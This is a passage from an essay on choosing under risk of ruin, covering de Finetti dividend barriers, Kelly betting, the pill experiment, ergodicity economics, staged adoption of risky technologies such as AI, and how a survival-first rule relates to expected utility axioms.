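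De Finetti proposed that the insurer should instead maximise the expected value of the dividends it pays before ruin, with later payments counting for less:

> D₀ + r × D₁ + r² × D₂ + …

Here D₀ is the dividend paid now, D₁ is the dividend paid next year, and so on until ruin, and r is a discount factor below 1. In his simple model, where the company gains or loses one unit each year, the best policy is to set a barrier and pay out everything above it.

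Suppose a company has 3 units in reserve, is ruined if the reserve reaches zero, and has a 60% chance of a gain each year. If r is 0.95, different barriers give the following results.

| Reserve above which the company pays everything out | Expected value of dividends | Average time until ruin |
|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | 3.33 units | 2.5 years |
| 3 units | 3.71 units | 21 years |
| 5 units | 3.02 units | 65 years |
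| 10 units | 1.28 units | 594 years |
| never pays | 0 | 70% chance of no ruin |

The best barrier for the owners is 3 units. With that barrier, the company will eventually be ruined, because its reserve never rises above 3 and it will at some point have three bad years in a row. Raising the barrier to 5 units reduces the value of the owners' dividends by 19% and makes the company last about three times as long on average. Oprea's subjects faced a similar choice and kept too much cash in reserve.

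De Finetti's objection to companies that only minimise their chance of ruin is convincing, but his alternative values survival only for the dividends it makes possible. That may suit shareholders, who can invest elsewhere if one company fails. It suits policyholders less well, and it would be a poor way to treat a loss that left no alternatives.

*Optimal Dividend Payment in De Finetti Models* (2020) maximises dividends subject to a cap on the chance that the company is ever ruined. The company can satisfy such a cap and still pay dividends forever if it keeps raising the level of reserves at which it pays them. For example, suppose it starts with 10 units and pays out one unit when it first reaches 11, another when it reaches 12, and so on. Its chance of never being ruined is 96.6%, compared with 98.3% if it pays nothing.

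The company can have a chance of surviving forever without keeping all its profits. Under this policy it eventually pays out about half of them, and its reserve still grows without limit. De Finetti was right that the reserve must grow this way for the company to have that chance, because a bounded reserve makes ruin certain in this model.

Over a finite horizon, the company can keep a fixed barrier. *Optimization of dividend and reinsurance strategies under ruin probability constraint* (2010) finds that if the best barrier for the owners already keeps the chance of ruin within the cap, the cap makes no difference. If not, the company should raise the barrier until its chance of ruin equals the cap, which meets the cap with the smallest loss of dividends.

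The company can also choose its total dividend first and then minimise the chance of ruin. *Some Optimisation Problems in Insurance with a Terminal Distribution Constraint* (2022) starts from a target for the company's surplus at the end of the period. The target fixes the total dividend, so minimising the chance of ruin only determines when to pay it. This prevents the company from hoarding its surplus, but whoever sets the target has already decided how much safety to give up.

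### The pill experiment

Companies can calculate a price for survival, but people who risk their own lives may not have a consistent one. The economist Kenneth Arrow observed in 1966 that most people prefer five cents to two cents, and two cents to death. Expected utility theory implies that they should accept some very small chance of death for the extra three cents, which Arrow conceded might sound outrageous at first. If a life is worth $5.5 million, a figure the US Environmental Protection Agency has used, the highest acceptable chance is about 5 in a billion.

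Chanel and Chichilnisky (2011), in *Valuing life*, report an experiment with a much larger reward. In February 1998, the members of a French economics research centre received an email asking them to imagine a billion identical pills, one of which was lethal, and to say whether they would swallow one for a million francs, tax-free. Of the 64 people who replied, 33 refused. When the question was asked again in January 2009, 77 of 120 refused.

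Chanel and Chichilnisky give the reward as $220,000. (At the 1998 exchange rate it was closer to $170,000, which would lower the following figures by about a quarter.) Let L be the value people place on their own lives. If they value money and life on the same straight scale, they are exactly indifferent when the expected loss from the pill equals the reward:

> L × 1/1,000,000,000 = $220,000

So anyone who refuses the pill must value their life at more than L = $220 trillion, several times the world's annual output at the time. Studies of how much money people accept for dangerous work and other risks usually put the value of a life at $1.7 million to $7 million. At $7 million, the expected cost of taking the pill is less than one cent.

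People don't act as though their lives were worth $220 trillion. In the mortality table Buffon used, a 56-year-old man had about a one-in-a-billion chance of dying in any given second. In 2009, one participant switched from no to yes because everyday life carried much larger risks without such a high reward.

Poor knowledge of probability probably doesn't explain the refusals, since 84% of the participants had taken or taught graduate courses in statistics. Chanel and Chichilnisky suggest that those who refused focused on the frightening outcome and ignored its probability. Some may also have doubted that only one pill was lethal, but this doubt would have to be very large. Someone who valued their life at $7 million would refuse on this calculation only if they put the chance of death at about 3% or higher.

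Family circumstances seem to have influenced some answers. Of the 57 people who replied both times, 12 switched from yes to no and 3 from no to yes. Nine of the 15 had had a child in between, and one explained that even a tiny extra risk now seemed unacceptable because of what it could mean for the children. But having children did not significantly predict who refused in either year, and the groups were small.

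*Risk aversion and Catastrophic risks* (Blasco and Chichilnisky, 2018) shows that people with some risk-averse utility functions would also refuse the pill while putting a more ordinary value on their lives, between $1.7 million and $7 million. One such function implies almost no risk aversion in small gambles. It values an even chance of $100 or $200 at $149.98, just below the expected value of $150.

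They argue that no such function can explain people who would refuse however small the chance of death. The continuity axiom of expected utility theory implies that taking a pill is the better choice once enough of the pills are harmless. But the emails covered only one probability, so a refusal does not show that the person would also refuse if the chance of death were one in a trillion.

Chanel and Chichilnisky propose a different theory, in which people give extra weight to catastrophic outcomes however unlikely they are. When there are only a few possible outcomes, it works roughly like this:

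> value = λ × expected utility + (1 − λ) × utility of the worst outcome

Suppose λ is 0.9 and a life is worth $3 million. Introducing any possibility of death then costs 10% of $3 million, or $300,000. That is more than the reward, so the person refuses the pill however small the chance of death. But this assumes that someone who refuses the pill cannot die. If people take account of the ordinary risk of dying, the worst outcome is death whichever option they choose, so the extra term no longer gives them a reason to refuse.

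The survival rule similarly implies that anyone trying to live as long as possible should swallow the pill if they can use some of the money to make themselves safer. The reward could pay for a safer car or better medical care. If this reduced their risk of dying within the next ten years by even one in a million, the reduction would be a thousand times larger than the risk from the pill.

The refusals are thus weak evidence for the survival rule, even as a description of behaviour. They suggest that many people react strongly to a deliberate risk of death, but the question was hypothetical, and an offer of real money might have changed some answers. They are also a poor basis for setting an exchange rate, because a government that valued every life at $220 trillion would have to spend its entire budget on reducing a single small risk.

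A more ordinary price can still justify a great deal of caution when many lives are at stake. According to *How much should governments pay to prevent catastrophes*, standard cost-benefit analysis implies that governments should spend much more than they do on reducing catastrophic risk. For example, at $5.5 million per life, counting only the people who would die, reducing the chance of a disaster that kills 100 million people by 1 in 10,000 would be worth up to $55 billion. If the disaster were extinction and the calculation included future generations, the price could be so high that no realistic gain would justify the risk. Using the exchange rate would then lead to the same choices as putting survival first.

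## Making the gamble smaller or reversible

Someone who can change a gamble so that losing no longer means ruin may not have to give up any chance of survival to pursue the gain. One way is to stake less, as Norton's player did by swapping two tosses of Game 1000 for a hundred tosses of Game 10. Other ways are to wait or to start in a way that can be undone.

### Kelly betting

In *A New Interpretation of Information Rate* (1956), John Kelly of Bell Labs worked out how much to stake on a repeated favourable bet. He imagined a gambler who hears baseball results over a private wire before the betting closes. The wire sometimes garbles a result. Suppose it is right 60% of the time and the gambler can bet at even money.

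Staking everything on every game maximises expected wealth, which grows by 20% per game. But a single loss leaves the gambler with nothing, and the chance of winning ten games in a row is 0.6¹⁰, or 0.6%. Kelly said the high expected value "would be little comfort" to a gambler who was almost certainly broke.

Suppose the gambler instead stakes a fixed fraction f of current wealth each time. A win multiplies wealth by 1 + f and a loss multiplies it by 1 − f. In a long series about 60% of the bets win, so the long-run growth rate per round, in logarithms, is:

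> G = 0.6 × ln(1 + f) + 0.4 × ln(1 − f)

G is highest where a slightly larger stake would add as much through the wins as it takes away through the losses:

> 0.6/(1 + f) = 0.4/(1 − f), so f = 0.2

For any favourable even-money bet, the answer is the chance of winning minus the chance of losing. The last column below shows how much a gambler who started with $100 has after winning exactly 60 of 100 bets.

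| Stake | Growth of expected wealth per round | Long-run growth per round | Wealth after 60 wins and 40 losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0% | 0% | $100 |
| 10% | 2% | 1.5% | $450 |
| 20% | 4% | 2.0% | $749 |
| 40% | 8% | −0.2% | $78 |
| everything | 20% | ruin | $0 |

At a stake of 40%, expected wealth after 100 rounds is about $220,000, but a gambler with ordinary luck loses money. A few extremely lucky runs account for nearly all of that average. Any stake above about 39% shrinks wealth in the long run, even though each bet is favourable.

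Kelly's rule uses logarithms because winnings multiply when the gambler reinvests them. Kelly stressed that the rule does not depend on how much the gambler values money. If the gambler's wife allowed him one dollar a week to bet and he could not reinvest his winnings, he should maximise the expected value of each bet. The theory also requires that the gambler can vary his stake.

### How Kelly betting differs from the survival rule

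A gambler who never stakes everything, and whose money is infinitely divisible, never reaches zero. If ruin means having nothing, every stake below 100% of the gambler's money has the same chance of survival, so the survival rule gives no basis for choosing between them. Using expected value to break the tie leads to a worse choice, because 99% then ranks above 98%, and 99.9% above 99%.

If ruin means losing half the starting wealth, a gambler following the survival rule would not bet at all. Kelly's gambler has a 40% to 50% chance of losing that much at some point. The upper limit comes from the same reasoning as Lundberg's bound. With Kelly's stake of 20%, the average of 1/wealth stays constant, since 0.6/1.2 + 0.4/0.8 = 1. Halving wealth doubles 1/wealth, so at most half of all such gamblers can ever fall that far. A gambler who stakes 10% keeps three quarters of the growth rate and has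 at most a 12% chance of ever losing half. Many investors who like Kelly's reasoning stake only half the amount it implies.

Kelly's rule and the survival rule also differ when some risk of ruin is unavoidable. Kelly's formula uses the same logarithm as Bernoulli's, so it gives every option with any chance of total loss the same score, whether that chance is 1% or 50%. The survival rule can still rank the option with a 1% chance higher.

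Kelly's criterion is only one way to trade growth against safety. *A new long-term measure of sustainable growth under uncertainty* divides the average growth rate by its standard deviation, and by that measure the best stake on this 60% bet is zero.

### Samuelson's objection

Kelly showed that in an endless game, a gambler who stakes 20% will almost certainly pull ahead of one who stakes any other fixed fraction, and stay ahead. The economist Paul Samuelson accepted this but denied that everyone should therefore bet that way. In *The "Fallacy" of Maximizing the Geometric Mean in Long Sequences of Investing* (1971), he argued that maximising long-run growth need not maximise expected utility, even approximately, however long the series. In *Why We Should Not Make Mean Log of Wealth Big* (1979), he conceded that someone who follows Kelly will, "with odds that go to one as N soars, beat me",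 where N is the number of plays. Ross (1999) summarises Samuelson's objection as being that this kind of convergence is too weak to determine what people should do.

One stake can be likely to finish ahead of another and still do far worse when luck is bad. Over 100 rounds of the 60% bet, a gambler who stakes 20% of their money each round finishes ahead of one who stakes 10% if they win at least 58 rounds, and the chance of that is about 70%. But with only 50 wins, the larger stake turns $100 into $13, while the smaller one leaves $61. The chance of 50 or fewer wins is about 2.7%. Someone who minds such losses enough can reasonably prefer the smaller stake. For a person whose utility is −1/wealth, the best stake is about 10% however many rounds remain.

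In *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections to Kelly capital growth*, Ziemba (2016) defends Kelly betting but agrees with Samuelson on the theory. He illustrates the danger of Kelly betting with 1,000 simulated series of 700 bets, starting from $1,000. Every bet paid back an average of $1.14 for each dollar staked. With full Kelly stakes, the median series ended with $17,269, but the worst ended with $18, a loss of more than 98%. With half the stakes, the median was $8,043 and the worst result was $145. The investor ended up no better off in 130 series with full Kelly stakes and in 46 with half Kelly. None of these investors went bankrupt in the strict sense, but a firm that lost 98% of its capital would be in much the same position as a bankrupt one.

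Kelly had already allowed for part of this when he wrote that, if the game stops after a fixed number of bets, the right stake depends on how the gambler values being broke compared with having a fortune. So the disagreement is mostly about whether an endless game is a good model of the choice.

### Changing odds

Kelly's formula also assumes that the gambler knows which bets will be offered. In 2008, Edward Thorp, the mathematician who brought Kelly betting to blackjack, described what can happen when the gambler doesn't know. He named the problem Proebsting's paradox after Todd Proebsting, who had pointed it out to him.

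Suppose a gambler bets 25% of their wealth, the stake given by Kelly's formula, on a fair coin toss that pays 2 to 1. Before the toss, the odds improve to 5 to 1 for new bets. Without another bet, the gambler will have 1.5 times their original wealth after a win and 0.75 times after a loss. Betting a further 22.5% of the original wealth maximizes growth, bringing the total stake to 47.5%. If the odds had been 5 to 1 from the start, the best stake would have been 40%. The total is higher here because the first 25% was bet at worse odds.

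If the odds keep doubling (2 to 1, 4 to 1, 8 to 1 and so on), the gambler stakes another quarter of whatever is not yet at risk with each new offer. After ten offers, about 94% of the original wealth is staked on one toss. The total approaches 100% as the offers continue, so the method can bring the gambler arbitrarily close to ruin, even though it seemed unable to cause it.

The mistake is to treat each offer as the last. A gambler who knows there is an even chance of being offered 5 to 1 later should bet nothing at 2 to 1, even though that bet is favourable. Limiting the value of a holding doesn't prevent losses larger than the limit. A trader who may hold at most $1 million of one share can buy that much at $20, spend another $500,000 to return to the limit when the price falls to $10, and do the same at $5. If the share then becomes worthless, the trader loses $2 million.

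### Growth over time instead of an average over possible worlds

The physicist Ole Peters thinks Kelly's reasoning should change the theory of choice itself. An expected value averages over every possible outcome, as though many copies of the gambler each played once and shared the proceeds. A real gambler plays one round after another, so the average that matters to them is the one over time. A process is called ergodic when these two averages agree, and Peters argues that economists use expected values in cases where the averages differ.

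His standard example, reported in *In this particular battle between physicists and economists I'm taking the economists' side* (2020), is a coin flip that adds 50% to the player's money on heads and takes away 40% on tails. Expected wealth grows by 5% a round. But one head and one tail together multiply the money by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, a loss of about 5% a round. After 100 rounds, a player who started with $100 has expected wealth of $13,150, median wealth of 52 cents and a 14% chance of a profit.

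*Evaluating gambles using dynamics* (Peters and Gell-Mann, 2014) proposes judging a gamble by how fast it makes wealth grow over time. The chooser then needs no utility function, but has to specify how gains and losses build up. If gains and losses multiply, this is the same as maximising the average logarithm of wealth. If they add, as they did for the gambler with a dollar a week, it is the same as maximising expected value. Peters derives Bernoulli's formula this way in *The time resolution of the St Petersburg paradox*, and objects that utility functions are arbitrary enough to excuse reckless choices. *The time interpretation of expected utility theory* (2018) extends the correspondence to other kinds of growth.

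Economists have mostly been unimpressed. In *Economists' views on the ergodicity problem*, Doctor, Wakker and Wang (2020) reply that expected utility theory makes no assumption about ergodicity and needs no parallel worlds. It ranks probability distributions, including those of a choice that one person makes only once. They also give an example where choosing the higher average growth rate is a mistake. A person with $10,000 must choose between two processes, each lasting three rounds. Process A divides wealth by 1,000 every round, leaving a thousandth of a cent at the end. Process B multiplies wealth by ten with a probability of 99.99% each round and otherwise divides it by a number with 200,000 zeros. A has the higher average growth rate because B's rare loss is so large on a logarithmic scale. Yet almost everyone would choose B, which has a more than 99.9% chance of turning the $10,000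 into $10 million.

B would probably collapse if it ran for 7,000 rounds or more, so the example doesn't refute Peters for very long series. It does show that the length of the series has to be part of the question. (The survival rule picks B here, since a thousandth of a cent is ruin by anyone's standard.)

*'Ergodicity Economics' is Pseudoscience* (Toda, 2023) compares how maximising growth and expected utility theory divide money between shares and a safe investment. Suppose shares return 4 percentage points more than the safe investment on average and have a volatility of 20%. An investor who maximises growth puts 100% into shares. Expected utility theory divides that percentage by γ, a measure of aversion to risk, so an investor whose γ is 2 puts in 50%. The two agree only when γ is 1, which corresponds to logarithmic utility. Toda also complains that Peters's approach has produced few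 testable predictions and can't be used to decide how much to spend in youth, middle age and retirement.

In one experiment, reported in *Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans*, subjects' choices fitted roughly logarithmic utility when gains and losses multiplied and roughly linear utility when they added, as Peters's theory predicts. Doctor and colleagues, who examined an early version of the paper, offer another explanation. Subjects made 312 choices in each condition, and the experimenters later drew ten at random to determine the payment. Multiplied gains are harder to follow than added ones, and people tend to be more cautious when they can't work out the odds. The result therefore supports Peters's theory only weakly.

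The outcome of this argument matters little when the risk is ruin. Maximising growth over time makes sense for someone who will face many similar gambles and can choose the stake each time. For a single gamble with a chance of total loss, it has the same defect as Kelly's formula.

### The value of waiting to learn

Many decisions about technology can be delayed, even though the stake can't be adjusted after every round. In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and the economist Anthony Fisher, and separately the French economist Claude Henry, showed that an irreversible choice gives up the chance to act on later information, a loss that an ordinary calculation of expected value leaves out. Someone who builds on wild land today, for example, can't preserve it if people later learn that it was worth more undeveloped. This loss exists even for someone who isn't averse to risk.

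Suppose deploying a technology now gains 10 with a probability of 0.9 and loses 60 with a probability of 0.1:

> 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 60 = 3

A choice between deploying and never deploying favours deployment. Now suppose the chooser can wait, learn whether the technology is harmful, and deploy only if it is not, with the delay reducing the gain from 10 to 9:

> 0.9 × 9 = 8.1

Waiting gives up an expected gain of 0.9 but avoids an expected loss of 6. It would still be better than deploying now even if the delay cut the gain to 3.4. The comparison between deploying now and never deploying left out waiting, which is the best option.

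All of the benefit comes from learning. The next table assumes that a test sometimes misses the harm but never raises a false alarm, and that the chooser deploys if the test finds no harm.

| Choice | Expected value | Chance of avoiding the large loss |
|---|---|---|
| deploy now | 3.0 | 90% |
| wait and learn nothing | 2.1 | 90% |
| wait, test catches 15% of harmful cases | 3.0 | 91.5% |
| wait, test catches 50% | 5.1 | 95% |
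| wait, test catches all | 8.1 | 100% |

If the large loss is ruin, waiting is better under both the survival rule and expected value whenever the test catches more than 15% of harmful cases. With a poorer test, the two rules give different answers, because waiting lowers expected value but makes survival slightly more likely. Both results assume that waiting is itself safe. If the technology would reduce a background risk, each year of delay also carries some risk to survival.

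Being able to reverse a deployment can change which choice is best. If the chooser could withdraw a harmful technology after losing only 5, deploying now would be worth 8.5, which is more than waiting for a perfect test.

### Gradual adoption

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) extend this reasoning to a whole economy in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*. Each sector can keep an old technology or adopt a new one that improves faster. The new technology may cause a disaster, and some of the sectors using it will then be unable to switch back. The longer no disaster occurs, the less likely one becomes.

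In the numerical example, the technology has a 20% initial probability of being disastrous. If it is, the disaster takes 20 years on average to arrive. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a future disaster falls to about 8% after 20 years without one and 3% after 40. Half the sectors using the technology when disaster strikes cannot stop using it, and the yearly damage ranges from one to five times what they produce.

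A sector should adopt the new technology once the extra output this year exceeds the expected loss from a disaster striking this year and trapping it in that technology. Suppose the old technology improves by 2% a year and the new one by 2.6%. After 20 years, adoption adds about 13% to a sector's output. The expected loss is about 11% of output in the least dangerous sector, which should therefore adopt, and about 78% in the most dangerous, which should wait. Full adoption takes about 40 years.

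If the new technology improves by 3.8% a year instead, full adoption takes almost 60 years. Acemoglu and Lensman find it surprising that faster improvement delays adoption, but a more capable technology does more damage when people misuse it. Faster growth also puts more of the benefit in the distant future, so a short delay loses little by comparison. The result holds when damages are large, but faster improvement favours earlier adoption when damages are smaller than what the technology produces.

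The planner in this model is risk-neutral. Someone who chooses by expected value can therefore support slow, staged adoption without any special concern for survival, provided that mistakes are hard to undo and more is learned over time.

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, private firms adopt a risky technology too fast because they bear only part of the damage. They may also adopt it in the wrong order, with high-damage sectors going first. Acemoglu and Lensman mention disinformation produced with artificial intelligence (AI), which could be profitable for social media companies and disastrous for democracy. One remedy they study is a regulatory sandbox, in which low-damage sectors may use the technology freely and high-damage ones must wait until a set date. In the model, a well-chosen sandbox is always better than leaving firms alone, but the regulator has to know roughly which sectors are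 dangerous.

### Harms that people discover only through use

The case for delay depends on how people learn. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, evidence arrives at the same rate whether every sector uses the technology or none does. They assume this for simplicity and say that early adoption might instead speed up learning, or increase the risk.

In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024) assumes the opposite, that only use reveals harm and that wider use reveals it sooner. Suppose a technology has a 35% chance of being harmful. In each of two periods, it gains 10 if it is harmless and loses 20 if it is harmful. Using it everywhere for one period has an expected value of −0.5. Gans sets the chance of detecting the harm by the second period equal to the share of people using the technology in the first. Without discounting later payoffs,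 the options compare as follows.

| Policy | Expected value over two periods |
|---|---|
| never adopt | 0 |
| adopt fully, no way back | −1.0 |
| adopt 46% first, no way back | +1.0 |
| adopt fully, withdraw if harmful | +6.0 |
| wait while a laboratory finds out for certain | +6.5 |

When only use reveals harm, it makes sense to adopt quickly if adoption is reversible, even though the first period loses money on average. If adoption is irreversible, adopting about half is best, because it offers some chance of learning while limiting the damage. A perfect laboratory test is better than both here, but Gans doubts that such tests exist for technologies that interact with human behaviour. Testing before sale works well for medicines and building materials, but a social media algorithm can look harmless in a short trial and still change how people behave once everyone uses it.

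This is a serious objection to delay as a general policy, because a pause during which nobody learns anything postpones the technology's benefits and gains nothing. But the objection is much weaker when the risk is ruin, since learning by use requires that somebody is left to act on the first sign of harm. Gans's argument concerns damage that people can observe and then limit, such as job losses and misinformation.

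### Limits of small trials

Some gambles can't be made smaller. An organism that can reproduce and spread may put the whole environment at risk even if it is released in a single field, and nobody can recall dangerous instructions after giving them to ten people. The writer Scott Alexander has applied Kelly betting to technology, but that method relies on staking only a fraction of what one has, which is impossible when even the smallest deployment puts everything at risk.

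Splitting a deployment into stages also doesn't help if each stage can cause the same ruin. Ten stages that each carry an independent 0.5% chance of killing everyone give a 95.1% chance of survival, about the same as the 95% from a single release with a 5% chance of killing everyone. Stages reduce the risk only if an early one puts less at stake or produces evidence in time to cancel the later ones.

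How much evidence a trial produces depends on the kind of harm. If a product injures one user in 10,000, a trial with 1,000 users has only about a 10% chance of revealing it, while one with 30,000 users has a 95% chance. But if a harm appears only above a certain scale, a trial below that scale won't reveal it. Suppose a trading program is harmless when fewer than 30% of banks use it, but there is a 10% chance that it will crash the financial system once 30% do. A trial at 5% of banks will go well either way, so after a flawless year the chance that the program is dangerous is still 10%.

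## Whether the rule conflicts with expected utility theory

The survival rule can fit within expected utility theory, although people often treat the two as opposed. The theory lets choosers decide for themselves what each outcome is worth. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that people whose preferences between gambles satisfy a few axioms choose as though they were maximising the average of some utility function. The axioms don't specify the function, so someone who cares only about survival can use a very simple one.

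### A utility of 0 or 1

Give survival a utility of 1 and ruin a utility of 0. The expected utility of option *a* is then:

> 1 × P(survival | *a*) + 0 × P(ruin | *a*) = P(survival | *a*)

Maximising this expected utility is the same as maximising the chance of survival, so the pure rule satisfies the standard axioms. The chooser can rank any two gambles, and the rankings are never circular. The independence axiom holds because replacing part of a gamble with something equally good leaves the whole gamble equally good. The continuity axiom, which is a problem for a different version of the rule, also holds.

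Snow (1985), in *Risk and Uncertainty*, lists a further axiom for gambles over money, that a higher chance of the larger of two sums is always better. The pure rule breaks this axiom. If a person would survive whether they received $1 million or $1 billion, the rule ranks a 10% chance and a 90% chance of the billion equally.

The rule therefore conflicts with maximising expected payoff, and with any utility function that ranks some ways of surviving above others. For example, someone who gives ruin a utility of 0, a comfortable life 1 and a life in poverty 0.9 would accept up to a 10% chance of ruin to escape poverty. If poverty has a utility of 0.999, the limit falls to 0.1%. Someone who follows the survival rule gives poverty a utility of 1 and accepts no risk of ruin to escape it. All three people maximise expected utility but disagree about how bad poverty is compared with ruin.

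A firm can satisfy the axioms in each choice and still choose inconsistently over time. Suppose a firm always looks ten years ahead and has to pick one of two projects that start in five years. Project M carries a 2% risk of ruin in its first five years and none later. Project N carries a 1% risk in its first five years and a 5% risk in the next five. Today, the firm's horizon covers only the first five years of either project, so it prefers N. In five years, the horizon will cover all ten, and the firm will prefer M, which has a 98% chance of survival against 94% for N. The firm would therefore sign up for N now and pay to switch later. It could avoid this reversal by judging survival up to a fixed date instead of always looking ten years ahead.

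### Why putting survival first breaks continuity

Most people who like the rule want payoffs to matter at least as a tiebreaker, and that small change makes the rule inconsistent with expected utility theory.

If one outcome is better than a second, and the second is better than a third, continuity requires some probability at which a gamble between the best and the worst is exactly as good as having the middle one for sure. For example, a firm might have to choose between surviving with $5 million for sure and a gamble that leaves it either with $10 million or bankrupt.

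| Chance that the gamble succeeds | Choice if survival comes first |
|---|---|
| 90% | sure $5 million |
| 99.9999% | sure $5 million |
| anything else below 100% | sure $5 million |
| 100% | $10 million |

The firm prefers a certain $5 million to a gamble on $10 million if the gamble carries any risk of bankruptcy, but prefers the $10 million when both are certain. No utility function can reproduce this. If bankruptcy has a utility of 0, $5 million has 0.99 and $10 million has 1, the firm should gamble once the chance of success is above 99%. Raising 0.99 to 0.999999 moves the threshold closer to 100%, but a threshold below 100% remains unless the two sums have the same utility, and then the firm has no reason to prefer $10 million when both are certain. Representing the firm's preferences takes two numbers for each option, with the second used only to break ties in the first.

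The firm can still rank every pair of options and satisfy independence. The best-known argument against irrational preferences is that others can exploit them. Snow describes a person who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and who would pay a small fee for each swap, endlessly. Nobody can exploit the survival-first firm this way, because its preferences never form a circle. The objection to breaking continuity is instead that it leads to bad choices, such as giving up $5 million to avoid a one-in-a-trillion risk of bankruptcy.

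### From survival to expected utility

Some economists have argued in the other direction, from survival to expected utility. Karni and Schmeidler (1986), in *Self-preservation as a foundation of rational behavior under risk*, made self-preservation the basis of rational choice. The idea can be explained with elementary probability. Suppose an animal's chance of surviving the winter depends on how much food it has stored: 50% with 10 units, 80% with 20 and 90% with 30. An even chance of 10 or 30 units gives it:

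> ½ × 50% + ½ × 90% = 70%

A sure 20 units gives the animal an 80% chance of survival, so it should take them, even though both options provide 20 units on average. This is an expected utility calculation in which the utility of food is the chance of survival. An observer who knew nothing about winters would conclude that the animal was risk-averse and valued each extra unit less than the one before. The Hlaváčeks' Pareto formula is another utility curve of this kind.

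So payoffs can matter a great deal under the pure rule, provided they affect later survival. The argument assumes that 20 units give the same chance of survival however the animal got them, which might not hold if it collected them in the open, near predators.

Finding that people maximise expected utility would not show that they care about survival. In the construction that Snow describes, the utility of any outcome is a probability. An outcome has a utility of 0.8 if the chooser is indifferent between it and a lottery with an 80% chance of the best outcome and a 20% chance of the worst. Anyone who maximises expected utility, and whose utilities have an upper and a lower limit, therefore behaves as if maximising the chance of "surviving" some imaginary lottery.

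The Hlaváčeks' Darwinian argument doesn't close this gap, because a family line can do best when its members don't each maximise an expected utility. Suppose birds can nest in a valley or on a hill. Each year either a flood destroys every valley nest or a storm destroys every hill nest, with equal odds, and each bird whose nest escapes leaves three offspring before dying. A single bird's nest has a 50% chance of escaping wherever it is, so the bird gains nothing by choosing at random. But if the whole line nests in the valley, it has a 50% chance of dying out each year, whereas if every bird chooses at random, about half the nests escape every year and a large line grows by about 50%. Fan, Tao and Li (2022), in *Evolutionary rationality of risk preference*, cite a similar result, in which mixing caution with indifference to risk can be the best strategy when a population faces both shared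 and individual dangers.

### Expected utility from a cap on ruin

Snow derives expected utility from the aim of keeping the chance of ruin below some limit, which is a weaker aim than maximising the chance of survival. This avoids assumptions about how much people enjoy wealth, which he considers impossible to verify.

Exponential utility gives the simplest illustration, using the same reasoning as Lundberg's bound. Suppose a trader has $10,000 and wants at most a 1% chance of ever going broke. Let κ be the number for which e^(−10,000κ) = 1%, which is about 0.00046. The trader should accept a bet with an uncertain gain X only if:

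> average of e^(−κX) ≤ 1

If every bet passes this test, the chance of ever going broke is at most 1%. The test is also an expected utility calculation, because a bet passes exactly when it doesn't lower the average of −e^(−κ × wealth).

The table shows how much the trader should demand in return for an even chance of losing a given sum.

| Possible loss | Smallest acceptable gain |
|---|---|
| $100 | $105 |
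| $1,000 | about $1,910 |
| $1,500 | about $11,600 |
| more than $1,505 | no gain is large enough |

The last row is too strict for a single bet. A trader with $10,000 who loses $2,000 still has $8,000. The test rejects the bet because it has to work for an endless series of bets and doesn't depend on how much money is left. Other policies could accept more bets under the same cap, for instance by taking larger risks when the trader is rich. The derivation therefore shows that maximising expected utility is one way to keep ruin below a limit, but not that it is the only way.

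Snow regards this freedom as an advantage. Under his approach, any increasing function with an upper limit can serve as a utility function over a suitable range of wealth, and people may treat a once-in-a-lifetime gamble differently from an ordinary one. His result is also compatible with Arzac's objection to a fixed cap on a single decision, because the trader's cap covers a series of decisions, each of which maximises an expected utility.

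### Extra weight for rare catastrophes

In *An axiomatic approach to choice under uncertainty with catastrophic risks*, Chichilnisky (2000) argues that expected utility theory gives too little weight to unlikely disasters. She proposes three axioms, which require the value of a gamble to change smoothly and in proportion to the utilities of its outcomes, to be sensitive to events of low probability, and to be sensitive to events of high probability.

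She proves that expected utility fails the second axiom when utility is bounded. Suppose utilities run from 0 to 1 and one option's expected utility is 0.06 higher than another's. Changing what happens in an event with a 1% probability can move each option's expected utility by at most 0.01, so the first option still has the higher expected utility however terrible the event becomes.

But "insensitive" has a narrow meaning here, because the threshold depends on the options the chooser is comparing. If two options are identical except that one carries a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe, expected utility favours the other. Chichilnisky also points out that losing all of the United States' farm produce would reduce its GDP by at most about 2.5%. That is a good reason not to measure famine by its effect on GDP, and a utility function that counted the people who starved would not understate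 the harm in this way.

Her axioms lead to a formula with an extra term for catastrophes. In the pill experiment that term was a fixed weight on death, but in the general theorem it leaves out some catastrophes. Suppose the possible states of the world are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, each half as likely as the one before. The extra term depends only on what utility approaches as the state number goes to infinity. A disaster that happens only in state 20, with a probability of about one in a million, gets no extra weight, and neither does any finite list of such disasters.

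Chichilnisky's example of an electricity company doesn't fit the theorem either. The company wants to maximise expected output and minimise the probability of a blackout. Suppose it subtracts 500 units of output for a blackout, so that a plan with an output of 100 and a 1% risk scores 95. This score is an expected utility, where utility is output minus 500 if there is a blackout. By her proof, it fails the second axiom. In practice, the company can account for blackouts by setting a large enough penalty, without new axioms.

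*Risk and Tradeoffs* offers a better reason for caring about the worst case. In expected utility theory, all caution comes from how much a person values each outcome. If someone prefers a sure $50 to an even chance of $100, the first $50 must be worth more to them than the second. Buchak imagines Bob, who values both equally but still prefers the sure $50 because it guarantees him something. She thinks a rational person has to decide how much risk of a worse result to accept for a chance of a better one, and that the theory is wrong to allow only one answer.

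In her approach, a gamble is worth its minimum plus some fraction of the possible improvement. Expected utility uses the probability of the improvement as the fraction. Bob might use the square of the probability, which makes the coin toss worth $25 to him. He would then refuse Cowen's game at a 51% chance of winning, and play only if the chance were above about 71%.

This breaks the independence axiom, as many people do when they face two choices devised by Allais. Most prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. Most also prefer a sure $1 million to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. No utility function allows both preferences. The survival rule doesn't explain them, even if winning nothing counts as ruin, because it always picks the better chance of winning something, which is the 11% chance in the first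 choice and the sure million in the second. People who follow the rule are therefore more consistent than most people in these choices.

### Whether irreversible failure puts survival first

By contrast, Kirk's argument for putting survival first doesn't assume that anyone prefers to do so. Kirk rules out any dependence on payoffs after failure, and also requires expected utility to decide between strategies with equal chances of survival. The proof goes wrong at the remaining condition, survival locality.

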